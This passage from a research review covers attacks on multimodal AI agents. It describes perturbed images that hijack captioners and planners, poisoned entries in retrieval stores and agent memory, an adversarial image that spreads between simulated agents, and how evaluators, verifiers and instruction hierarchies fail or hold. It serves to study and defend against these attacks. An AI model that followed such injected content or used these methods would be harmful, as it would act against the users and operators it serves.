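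Here $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the image and text encoders of four public CLIP models. When GPT-4V captioned the altered pictures, it gave the attacker's description 71% of the time. Without the second term, the rate was 46%, and with a single CLIP model it was at most 31%.

The table gives the results for agents with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Captions that carried the attack (%) | Attacker's goal reached (%) |
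|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written in the listing | Nothing | – | 40 |
| Captioner attack | The captioner's weights | 92 | 31 |
| CLIP attack, GPT-4o writes the captions | Public encoders | 38 | 19 |
| CLIP attack, no captions | Public encoders | – | 10 |

A captioner gives an attacker who can alter only a picture almost as much influence as one who can write instructions. Adding captions raised the attack success rate from 10% to 19% even when GPT-4o wrote them itself, probably because the model captions each picture separately, whereas the same picture is a small detail in the screenshot. In a simplified test, GPT-4V or a similar model had to pick the picture that matched the attacker's description from a row of four.

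The agent chose the altered picture 29% of the time when the picture was 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, and 55% of the time when it was 256 pixels wide in a 512-pixel screenshot. Accurate text beside the pictures cut these rates to 13% and 38%.

The study's headline 67% success rate comes from the captioner attack on an agent with GPT-4V, a closed model, as the planner. The attacker had the captioner's weights, so the figure doesn't apply to an agent that sends screenshots straight to a closed model. With GPT-4o as the planner, the attack succeeded 31% of the time. Wu and colleagues guess the rate was lower because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to rank the user's instructions above other text. They had also chosen the wording of their written injections to work on GPT-4V, which may explain some of the gap if they reused that wording in the captions.

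### Tracing the attacker's influence

To find out which part of an agent lets an attack through, Wu and colleagues devised the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework. It draws the agent as a graph, with a node for each part and an arrow for each result that one part passes to another. Each arrow $e$ has a weight:

$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the content passed along the arrow in a given run, and $p_e$ is its distribution. $\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)$ is 1 if a later part that followed $c$ perfectly would reach the attacker's goal, and 0 if not. The weight is therefore the highest success rate the attacker could get from that content alone.

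In the GPT-4o agent, the arrow from the captioner to the planner has a weight of 0.92, and the arrow out of the planner has a weight of 0.31. This means the planner ignored about two in three poisoned captions. Each weight depends only on the parts before it, so researchers can measure it once and reuse it when they change a later part.

### How self-checks changed the results

Wu and colleagues then added an evaluator that allowed one retry. In a separate agent, they added a value function that scored three candidate actions. They gave each part either the true caption or the poisoned one. The table shows how often the attacker's goal was reached, in per cent.

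| Agent | Only the planner gets the poisoned caption | Only the checker gets it | Both get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 31 | – | – |
| Evaluator and one retry | 25 | 8 | 36 |
| Tree search with a value function | 26 | 8 | 38 |

Attacks hijacked the agent's first attempt in 31% of cases. With the true caption, the evaluator rejected some of these attempts but accepted the others, which made up 18% of all cases. Hijacked retries added another 7 percentage points, for a total of 25%.

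With the poisoned caption, the evaluator accepted 21 points of hijacked first attempts, and retries added another 15 points of hijacks. Only 10 points of hijacked first attempts were left to retry, so at least 5 of those 15 came from tasks in which the first attempt hadn't reached the attacker's goal. In those tasks, the evaluator gave the attacker a second chance, and sometimes it also wrote a note that pushed the planner towards the attacker's goal.

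Tree search has a similar weakness. It considers actions that the planner rates as unlikely, and a value function given the poisoned caption may score one of them highest. This is how the attack reached its goal 8% of the time even when the planner had the true caption.

An evaluator that reads the planner's caption can't provide independent evidence that the caption is true. Suppose the user wants the cheapest jet ski, and a poisoned caption lists a $3,500 model at $500. The planner picks it, and the evaluator checks the choice against the same caption, sees the lowest price and approves. The evaluator can still notice other problems, such as a comment the user never asked for, which may be why it rejected about a third of hijacked attempts.

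In an ordinary agent, both parts would normally receive the same caption, so the last column of the table is the realistic one. The increases are modest, and part of them may be due to chance. On 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 36% is ten tasks, and the rise to 38% is 14.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o caption each picture separately and override the page's text when the two disagreed. This check cut the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero, but it needs many extra calls to the model because 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures. An attacker who knew about the check could switch to the CLIP attack, which fooled GPT-4o's own captions 38% of the time.

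### Phone agents, one module at a time

In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on phone agents, as Wu's group did on browser agents. (A different Yang group pasted decoy icons onto screenshots.) They ran 34 attacks on the agents' perception, reasoning, memory and collaboration modules. The attacker could plant a picture or text in an app's icon or name, a wallpaper or a web page.

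MobileAgent finds an app by running a text reader (OCR) on the screen and tapping the matching name. In one attack on this step, the attacker perturbs the icon of their own app so that the text reader outputs "Chrome" there. One loss keeps the detection box in place around the icon's text, and another changes the text read inside the box. The researchers alternated between the two because optimising either alone never worked. The attack needs the text reader's weights, and the researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation. It succeeded 38% of the time from an app icon and 46% to 47% from a wallpaper.

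The next table compares attacks that use plainly readable text, which need no access to the model's weights, across the modules. The figures are attack success rates in per cent on screenshots from a public Android dataset. An attack disrupts a task if it changes the agent's action to any wrong one.

| Attacker's aim and channel | Fool the text reader | Instruct the main model | Same, with long-term memory | Same, with a reflection agent |
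|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a choice, from an app icon | 35.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Steer a choice, from a wallpaper | 68.5 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 7.1 |
| Disrupt the task, from a wallpaper | 72.6 | 87.9 | 98.0 | 6.6 |
| Disrupt the task, from a web page | – | 90.1 | 95.6 | 23.2 |
| Extract the user's request, from an app | – | 65.1 | 14.0 | 32.7 |

The agent's choice was much easier to steer through the text reader than through the main model. A misplaced word is enough to mislead the text reader, while an instruction to the main model needs more space than an icon has. Long-term memory, a store of tutorials and user habits, made the agent more likely to follow instructions close to its task and less likely to reveal the user's request.

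The reflection agent lowered every rate in the table, which seems to contradict Wu's result. Yang and colleagues explain that the agent compares the planner's reasoning with the user's original request, which the attacker can't alter. MobileAgent-v2, the version with the reflection agent, also divides its work between agents in other ways, so reflection may not account for the whole reduction.

MobileAgent's self-check, called reflection, did little when its text reader was wrong. In tests on real and simulated phones, an icon bearing the word "Chrome" fooled the agent 83% of the time with or without reflection. The same word on a wallpaper stopped it from opening the real app in 100% of attempts without reflection and 92% with it. The reflection agent detected that something was wrong but got the same bad location from the text reader on every retry. AppAgent, which picks from numbered elements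 on the screen, fell for neither trick, but it chose the attacker's product every time the product's picture contained an instruction.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Instead of adding an evaluator, this approach has a single model spend longer on the same input, and it appears to help against written instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI reports that giving its o1 models more computing time cut the success of prompt injection to zero in most settings. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that open reasoning models also generally resisted injection better with a larger reasoning budget.

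The evidence on perturbed images is weaker. OpenAI tested its vision model on images that other researchers had perturbed to fool Google's Bard, not the model under test. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. The images had fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. More reasoning made the new model more accurate on them, but also on the clean originals, so some of the gain is general accuracy rather than resistance to the perturbations.

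*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies attackers who have the model's weights. Extra reasoning helped against them only when the model was already fairly robust, for example because the researchers had trained its image encoder on perturbed images. Careful reasoning about a corrupted image still starts from the wrong facts. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), reasoning in steps tied to parts of the image made models more accurate but also more sensitive to perturbations.

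*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that long reasoning can shift a model's attention from the image to the text. If that holds for agents, a poisoned caption could influence the planner more the longer it reasons, though none of these studies tested this.

### Newer captioners, text readers and verifiers

Captioners built on standard parts remain easy to control for an attacker who has the weights. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks designed to force a chosen caption succeeded almost every time on LLaVA, an open model, with its usual CLIP encoder. Earlier robust encoders resisted small perturbations but mostly failed against larger ones of 8/255. The study's own training method suppressed the attacks and still produced good captions.

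Recent attacks on text readers mostly garble the output and don't let the attacker choose it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) describes an attack on newer OCR models that aims to cause omissions and errors and needs only the text the models return. *AIRRI* (2026), which aims to make documents that people can read and machines can't, measured a character error rate of 58% for one newer model, GOT-OCR, at a large perturbation budget of 64/255. At 8/255 the rate was about 20%, against 4% to 6% for two conventional readers. Some of GOT-OCR's errors probably didn't come from the attack, because it was trained on whole pages but tested on single lines. Garbled text can make an agent miss a warning or fail its task, but it doesn't let the attacker give the agent a command.

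Several agents can also make the same mistake. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked a system in which a lead agent and six specialists answered questions about photographs. When the attack came through the picture or the accompanying text, 58.8% of the failures involved several agents giving the same or compatible wrong answers. Reflection reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 54.6% to 46.0% with a small Qwen model, but only from 42.0% to 39.4% with GPT-4o.

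Using two different models as checkers doesn't guarantee independence. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 checked the screenshot and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the page's code, but a fake cookie notice and a perturbed advert still got through. The perturbation made the agent's own vision model give a plausible explanation and location, so the answer the checkers reviewed looked right.

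A second channel adds little protection if the attacker controls both, as with a page's picture and its code. *PP3D* (2025) describes a browser tool that detects manipulative pages from their appearance and the text OCR finds on them. Under the strongest combined attack on picture and text, the tool detected only 4% of such pages, although training on attacked examples helped considerably.

*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) reports a better result for checkers that allow an action only after finding specific support for it in the page's code, accessibility tree or visible text. After the researchers patched four weaknesses, none of 1,700 attacks got through. With one patch removed, all 100 attacks that used lookalike characters got through. The same team wrote both the attacks and the patches. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on page metadata got past the parser.

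Some newer verifiers inspect the computer instead of judging the agent's screenshots. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), the screenshots didn't show whether an agent had turned on "Do Not Disturb", so the verifier checked the system settings with shell commands and found that the agent hadn't. *VeriCUA* (2026) also examines the state of the machine after the agent finishes. Neither study tested its verifier against an attacker. A doctored product photo can't change the system settings or the total on an order, but a verifier that opened the product page to check the agent's choice would see the same photo.

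## Can a poisoned image go on working from an agent's memory or document store?

A poisoned image can keep working for as long as it stays in storage and the agent's search keeps retrieving it. An attack on a live page requires the agent to see the image while it does the user's task, but an image in a document store or long-term memory can take effect weeks later, when a related question comes up. So far, researchers have shown this only with models that answer questions or chat, not with screen-reading agents, though such agents could consult the same kinds of store before they act.

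### How software finds a stored picture

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for items related to the user's question, and the model answers from what the search returns. Multimodal RAG does this with pictures as well as text. An encoder turns each item into an embedding when it enters the store. Encoders such as CLIP put pictures and text in one space, so the words "blue mug" land near a photo of a blue mug. The search scores every image $I$ against the question $q$ and passes the $k$ best to the model:

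$$S(q, I) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E_{\text{text}}(q),\, E_{\text{image}}(I)\big)$$

Other systems have a model write a caption for each picture and then search the captions, but still give the model the picture itself.

A poisoned item must be retrieved and must then change the model's answer. Suppose the search returns three items and the best genuine ones score 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74. The poisoned item must score above 0.74 to reach the model, and it must then change the answer despite the two genuine items retrieved with it. An attacker who adds three items that score above 0.81 can fill all three places and leave the model with no genuine evidence.

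Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, combine the two conditions in one objective. (This is a different Liu group from those behind AgentHijack and the visual confused deputy.)

$$\max_{P}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{VLM}\big(Q_i,\,R(Q_i, D\cup P)\big)=A_i\Big]$$

Here $Q_1$ to $Q_M$ are the questions the attacker targets, and $A_i$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants for $Q_i$. $D$ is the genuine store, $P$ is the set of items the attacker adds, and $R$ returns the $k$ best matches. The bracket is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise.

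PGD can't optimise this directly, because an item is either in the top $k$ or not, which leaves no gradient to follow. Liu and colleagues therefore split the objective in two. Each poisoned item should score higher than every genuine item for its question, and the model should give the wrong answer when it sees that item alone. The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since any item in the top $k$ reaches the model.

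### Five false entries among half a million

In the tests, each entry in the store pairs a picture with a paragraph, and the user's question also includes a picture. For example, a user might send a photo of the White House and ask which building it is, while the attacker wants the answer to be "Buckingham Palace". The attacker's paragraph starts by repeating the user's question word for word to raise the similarity score. The rest is a false description, which GPT-4o rewrites until GPT-4o itself gives the wrong answer.

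In a "dirty-label" attack, the attacker pairs the false paragraph with a copy of the user's photo. This needs no knowledge of the system, but a moderator could see that the photo and the paragraph don't match. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker uses an image generator to draw a picture that fits the false paragraph, then uses PGD to adjust its pixels, within 32/255, until the whole entry's embedding is close to the question's. This adjustment requires the retriever's weights.

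Liu and colleagues chose 50 questions from each of two collections, InfoSeek with 481,782 entries and OVEN with 335,135. For each question, they added five poisoned entries to the collection, and the search returned three entries. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the dirty-label version produced the attacker's answer an average of 98% of the time on InfoSeek and 94% on OVEN. The clean-label version averaged 90% and 86%.

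Five entries make up about 0.001% of InfoSeek, but that proportion is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty because a poisoned entry competes in the search only with the few genuine entries closest to the question.

The clean-label entry works much less often if either of its two parts is removed. In tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InfoSeek, the success rate fell from 94% to 28% without the pixel changes, and to 32% without the user's question at the start of the paragraph.

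The attacker has to know the question in advance, including the user's photo. Rewording the question's text lowered the clean-label attack's success rate from 94% to 74% and barely affected the dirty-label attack, but these tests kept the original photo. A different photo of the same building would probably weaken the attack.

They tested several defences. The table gives the percentage of questions that received the attacker's answer before and after each defence, and the accuracy without an attack where they measured it. The results are for InfoSeek, except those for purification, which they tested on OVEN.

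| Defence | Clean-label | Dirty-label | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | 94 → 74 | 98 → 95 | – |
| Delete identical images | 94 → 94 | 98 → 54 | – |
| Search by picture only | 95 → 60 | 100 → 85 | 95 → 35 |
| Search by text only | 95 → 75 | 100 → 40 | 95 → 15 |
| Search by each and merge the results | 95 → 65 | 100 → 85 | 95 → 60 |
| Purify every image | 88 → 22 | 96 → 92 | 82 → 70 |

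Deleting identical images left the attacker with one copy of the photo instead of five, and that copy still succeeded on about half the questions. The filter compared file hashes, so an attacker could get past it by changing one pixel in each copy. The three changes to the search reduced accuracy severely, but those tests used only 20 questions, so each question changes the result by five percentage points. Purification, which uses an image generator to remove small perturbations, took 23 hours on four A100 GPUs. It did almost nothing against the dirty-label version, which has no perturbation to remove.

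### One picture and no text

In Poisoned-MRAG, the picture mainly helps the entry get retrieved, while the false answer is in the accompanying paragraph, where a filter can read it. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also relies mainly on false text accompanying the picture. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks against a single text check, which looks for injected instructions and then checks the facts against the web. The check blocked every entry from PoisonedEye, which uses written instructions, and often blocked entries from MM-PoisonRAG.

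Liang's own attack puts the false answer in the picture. The attacker adds one image per question, controls none of the text stored with it, and knows nothing about the models in the system. The attacker starts with a genuine photo that answers the question. One model plans a small edit that would make the photo show the wrong answer, an image editor applies it, and the first model checks the result. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the edit only has to change the feet.

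The edit is so small that it barely affects the search. A captioner describes a rooster and probably doesn't mention its toes, so the caption stays accurate and the search still finds the photo. The toes matter only when the model receives the photo with the question. In systems that compare embeddings directly, the edited photo also stays close to the original. In a sample of 180 pairs, 99% of the edited photos were within a cosine distance of 0.2.

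Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 poisoned images in stores of up to 30,000 everyday photos, with the search returning only the top match. In the largest stores, the search returned the poisoned image 57% to 88% of the time, depending on the store and the captioner or encoder. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the attacker's answer for 68% to 73% of the poisoned images they received. The end-to-end success rate, roughly the product of these two rates, ranged from 40.2% to 65.4%.

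The search returned the poisoned image less often from a larger store, where it competed with more photos. With GPT-5.4 writing the captions, the rate fell from 89% with 1,000 photos to 72% with 30,000.

Knowing the right answer didn't protect the models much. Without a picture, they answered about half the questions correctly. When given the poisoned picture, they switched to the attacker's answer on 62% of those questions. Attacks that changed a colour or replaced an object worked in more than 80% of cases, while attacks that changed the layout or the number of objects worked in less than 60%.

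The real success rate could be lower. The researchers counted only images that had passed the model's check, and 27% of the attempts to build one had failed, although an attacker could keep trying. They also describe adding the poisoned image to stores of general photos, without any genuine photo that answers the same question. An encyclopedia would probably have several pictures of a given bird, which would compete with the poisoned one. The same model approved the images and judged whether the answers matched the attacker's, which could inflate the rate somewhat.

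A standard detector for forged photos flagged 3.9% of the images, and the standard text check blocked 22.8% of their captions. When the poisoned image was the top match, giving the models the top three images instead of one lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

| | Poisoned-MRAG | Vis-Poison |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds | Five pictures with text per question | One picture per question |
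| The false answer is in | The text | The picture |
| Entries in the store | 335,135 or 481,782 | Up to 30,000 |
| Items the search returns | 3 | 1 |
| Model gives the attacker's answer | 86% to 98% | 40% to 65% |

### Pictures that an assistant remembers

Some assistants keep a long-term memory of earlier conversations, including pictures the user has shared, and search it when answering new questions. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, tested whether an attacker could corrupt this memory by changing only the pixels of a user's picture. The attacker needs to reach the picture before the assistant does, for example by breaking into an image host or planting code in a photo app. The attacker could also put a prepared picture on a web page and wait for the agent to save it.

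The LUCID attack doesn't require access to the assistant's models or memory. It uses three public CLIP encoders to shift the picture's embedding towards that of a different picture and its caption, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. This is much like the embedding-matching attacks on product photos, except that the altered picture stays in storage.

The researchers used 68 sessions of conversation between an assistant and five fictional users, mostly spread over months. In one test, they altered a picture that the surrounding conversation already described but left the user's words unchanged, so memory held accurate text next to a misleading image. In the other, they altered a picture on a new topic, so nothing in the earlier conversation contradicted it. They ran both tests on five memory designs, with GPT-4o answering the questions.

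| Memory design | How it stores and searches | Altered memory (%) | Planted memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | Keeps a plain list and returns the closest items | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| NGMemory | Links similar items and follows the links | 37.2 | 81.3 |
| AUGUSTUS | Links items that also share concepts | 48.3 | 43.8 |
| UniversalRAG | Decides whether to search text, pictures or nothing | 79.3 | 56.3 |
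| Mem0 | Has a model describe the picture, then stores short written facts | 61.8 | 37.5 |

The 61.6% average for altered memories overstates how often the assistant was wrong. It counts responses that resembled the attacker's chosen picture, and the tables don't show how often responses would resemble it without an attack. Correct answers fell by only about 17 percentage points because, according to Bouzidi and colleagues, the model could often answer from the text of the conversation.

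The measure for planted memories is stricter because the response had to contain the attacker's false claim. Bouzidi and colleagues report an average rate of 58.4%. But every rate in that column of the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from 16 questions. With so few questions, a measured rate of 44% is consistent with a true rate between about 25% and 65%, and the differences between designs are uncertain.

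Mem0 has the same weakness as agents that rely on a captioner. If the altered picture fools the model that describes it, the false claim enters memory as an ordinary sentence, and later searches find it like any other entry.

Simple image processing helped more than checking the captions. The researchers tested defences against planted memories on four of the designs, using the smaller GPT-4o mini. Blurring pictures before the assistant captioned them cut the attacks' average success rate from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression cut it to 18.8%. Having a language model check each caption before storage made no difference, because the false captions were fluent and plausible. These gains may not last once attackers prepare for the defences, as with the product-photo attacks.

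### Can one image spread between agents?

In the studies above, a poisoned image stays where the attacker put it. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that pass images to one another. Each agent used a copy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, and had an album of up to ten pictures. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and asked its partner a question about it. The partner saved the picture and answered.

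The researchers optimised one picture so that an agent that had it would always pick it, ask a harmful question chosen in advance, and give a harmful answer when a partner sent it the picture. They then put the picture into an album and let the agents talk.

The spread follows a simple model from epidemiology. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that have the picture in round $t$. A pair creates a new carrier only if the agent asking the question has the picture and its partner doesn't, which has probability $c_t(1-c_t)$. The picture then passes on with probability $\beta$. There are half as many pairs as agents, so new carriers add $\beta c_t(1-c_t)/2$ to the share in each round. Meanwhile, a fraction $\gamma$ of carriers lose the picture:

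$$c_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,c_t+\frac{\beta\, c_t(1-c_t)}{2}$$

While carriers are rare, each one creates about $\beta/2$ new carriers per round and has a probability $\gamma$ of losing the picture. The picture therefore spreads if $\beta > 2\gamma$ and dies out otherwise. Gu and colleagues treat the rounds as continuous time, which gives a formula for the number of rounds $T$ needed to get from one carrier among $N$ agents to a share $c_T$:

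$$T=\frac{2}{\beta-2\gamma}\left[\ln N+\ln\frac{c_T(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-c_T\beta}\right]$$

If the picture always passes on ($\beta=1$) and no agent loses it ($\gamma=0$), the continuous version reaches 90% of one million agents in 2 × (ln 1,000,000 + ln 9) = 2 × (13.8 + 2.2) ≈ 32 rounds. This is slightly too fast. The round-by-round equation gives 38, because it multiplies the number of carriers by at most 1.5 per round, while the continuous version multiplies it by about 1.65 at the start. Either way, the time grows with the logarithm of the population, so reaching 90% of a billion agents takes only 14 to 17 more rounds.

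In the million-agent simulation, nearly every agent produced the harmful text within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues started with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time. Starting from a single album would take roughly 14 to 17 more rounds. Their runs with 256 agents did start from a single album, and 90% of the agents were producing the harmful text after 16 to 19 rounds.

These results depend on several assumptions:

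- **Agents share and save pictures freely.** Every agent meets random partners and keeps whatever they send. Most real agents work for one user and have no such exchange.
- **The attacker has the models' weights.** The attack also worked when half the agents used a different open model, InstructBLIP, but the researchers had optimised the picture on both.
- **The picture keeps working in new conversations.** The researchers optimised it on 512 recorded exchanges. With perturbation budgets below 8/255, it sometimes continued to spread while the agents stopped producing the harmful text.
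- **Agents forget slowly.** With only two pictures per album, reaching 90% took about 23 rounds.

The albums of two also show where the equation fails. An agent receives a picture every other round, so new pictures should push out the harmful one after about four rounds, making $\gamma$ about 1/4. The equation then predicts that the share of carriers will level off at $1-2\gamma/\beta$, or 50%, but the actual share passed 90%. This is probably because carriers, once common, keep sending each other fresh copies, which the equation does not account for.

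The threshold is more reliable while few agents carry the image, and it gives defenders a target. With ten pictures per album, an agent keeps the harmful one for about 20 rounds and passes it on in about half of them. A filter would have to stop nine out of ten transfers for the outbreak to die out, and one that stopped half would only slow it down. Resizing, flipping and JPEG compression didn't stop the spread when the researchers had prepared the picture to withstand them and allowed a larger perturbation budget. Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defence that meets the threshold.

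## Why can an agent not treat everything in a picture as mere data?

An agent cannot treat everything in a picture as mere data because it has to take directions from the picture. To finish its task, it must act on many button labels, error messages and prompts such as "Click here to continue", even though other people wrote them. Developers of text systems have partial ways to separate instructions from data, but these depend on knowing who wrote what, and a screenshot doesn't include that information.

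### How text systems draw the line

A language model receives the developer's instruction and the document it should work on as one sequence of tokens. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to old payphones, which carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. A caller who played a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset could make free calls. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

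StruQ separates instructions from data in three steps. Software takes the two as separate inputs and joins them with tokens reserved as delimiters. A filter deletes any string in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats until nothing changes, because deleting one string can join two fragments into another. StruQ also fine-tunes the model on examples, up to half of which have an extra instruction in the data field that the correct answer always ignores.

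In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, an attack that copied the real delimiters made the undefended models print the attacker's word in 96% of attempts, but it never worked on the StruQ models. Injections optimised with the model's gradients still succeeded against the StruQ models 56% to 58% of the time.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but changes the training. Each example includes an answer to the trusted instruction and an answer to the injected one, and the model is trained to prefer the first. This cut the success rate of optimised attacks to below 10% in most tests. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) has since reported breaking fine-tuning defences with attacks designed around the model's architecture.

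In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above web pages and other tool output. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones.

These methods all need the surrounding software to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a wrong label is dangerous because the model has learned to give privileged text more weight. Attackers exploit this by forging labels inside tool output.

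### One picture, many authors

If an agent is buying a mug while the user's email is open beside the shop, its screenshot may contain the user's draft message, the browser's buttons, the shop's checkout controls, an advert and a stranger's review. The software can attach one label to the whole image, but no single label is right for all five. Even if the model could tell the regions apart, it would need an unusually deep instruction hierarchy to rank them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains five levels and reports no earlier published method with more than three or four.

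Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, extended the hierarchy to images. They rendered users' requests as pictures and trained two Qwen3-VL models to prioritize the system message over those requests. Training on text alone carried over only partly to images. In an attack that splits a harmful request between a picture and text, the smaller model complied fully in 27.0% of cases with only a safety prompt, 11.2% after text-only training and 5.4% after training on both text and images.

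But their system prompt told the model to treat any instruction in an image as part of the user's input. That suits a chatbot, whose images usually come from the user. On a screen-reading agent, it would give instructions in a stranger's review the same authority as the user's. Giving the whole screenshot only the authority of tool output might instead make the agent ignore the user's own note about which mug to buy.

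Delimiters can mark where an image starts and ends, but they can't separate an advert from the rest of the image, because the patches at the advert's edges also contain part of the surrounding page. A 300 by 250 pixel advert can touch 120 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, 40 of which straddle its edge. Most vision encoders also mix information between patches, so even the representations of the 80 patches inside the advert include information from outside it.

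Drawing a border around the advert doesn't replace the missing token. StruQ's filter keeps the real delimiters out of the data, so an attacker can only use imitations, which worked up to 96% of the time on undefended models and at most 1% on StruQ models. Pixels have no reserved values, so a web page can copy a border exactly. An attacker could draw a border that appears to end the untrusted region, then put an instruction after it. The agent's software could choose a random border colour for each screenshot, which the page couldn't predict, but it would first have to work out where the untrusted region begins and ends.

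### The agent has to take directions

An agent must follow some instructions from outsiders, even if it knows who supplied every pixel. Wallace and colleagues count "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" on a web page as an instruction to follow when the user has asked for the score. In their training data, however, they treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. This works for a model that reads search results and reports a score, but a shopping agent that applied the rule literally would stop when a page told it to click "Continue".

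Whether the agent should follow such an instruction depends on the task. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state this precisely. Their definition of a secure action $a$ includes these two conditions:

$$H(a)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \forall x\in I(a),\ \forall s\in L(x):\ \big(s\in S_{\text{auth}}\ \text{ or }\ H(a)=1\big)$$

- $H(a)$ is 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if not.
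- $I(a)$ is the set of inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- $L(x)$ is the set of sources that input $x$ came from.
- $S_{\text{auth}}$ is the set of authenticated sources, such as the logged-in user.

The other conditions are that the task is permissible, that the agent's steps so far serve it, and that information flows only where permissions allow. An indirect prompt injection occurs when an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the task. The table applies the formula to three of their examples, all from outsiders.

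| Outsider's text | User's task | Serves the task? | Result under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at 350°F | Follow this recipe | Yes | Allowed |
| Email all customer data to an outside address | Summarise customer emails | No | Blocked |
| Use the payment method ending in 9876 | Order ingredients for dinner | Yes | Allowed |

Siu and colleagues call the payment example a violation because only the user should choose the card, but their formula doesn't reflect this. It requires every action to serve the task, and any action that does so automatically passes the condition on sources, so the source never changes the result. A consistent version would require some decisions, such as which card to charge or where to send money, to come from authenticated sources.

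That repair is hard to apply to a screenshot. If $x$ is the whole image, $L(x)$ includes an outsider on almost any web page, so nearly every click traces back to someone the user never authorised. The decision then depends on $H$, a judgement of whether the click serves the user's request. Siu and colleagues present these functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate, for example by asking a language model to judge. An attacker can exploit the approximation by making the harmful step look like part of the job, as in the forum comments that present a harmful command as an installation step.

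### Meaning matters more than look

If an agent responds to what text means for its task, disguising the text should matter less than changing what it says. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested this on 600 pictures to which an attacker had added misleading text, such as the name of the wrong object. Two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures.

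| Version of the picture | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No misleading text | 88.9 |
| Misleading text | 57.1 |
| Same text with a changed look (blur, low contrast, new font, slight rotation, half size) | 64.6 |
| Changed meaning (vaguer word, nonsense, corrupted letters, deletion, blank patch) | 86.6 |

The comparison is slightly biased towards finding that meaning matters more than appearance. Four of the five changes to meaning left no word intact, so the result partly reflects that misleading text stops working once it is gone. The changes to appearance were also mild, with a rotation of only 6 degrees.

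An attacker needs text that the model can read, but beyond that the text's appearance matters much less. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images. Heavy blur cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral Large 3's from 74.5% to 26.7%. Letters 6 pixels high also worked much less well than larger ones, but size made little difference above 10 to 12 pixels.

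In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading text with words that varied in whether they were relevant to the question and whether they matched the picture. When the words were relevant, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher if they matched the picture than if they didn't, but matching made little difference when the words were irrelevant.

Their defence, also called QuISE, uses this finding. It locates text that might affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's original answer. Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks had caused, and made wrong about 1% or less of the answers that were right despite the attack.

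The defence lowers performance more when the model needs the text. On ordinary pictures with questions about the writing in them, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual score. An agent needs the text most of the time, because it can't pay the right price or press the right button if the defence has replaced "£12" and "Pay now" with irrelevant words.

### A doctored photo contains no instruction

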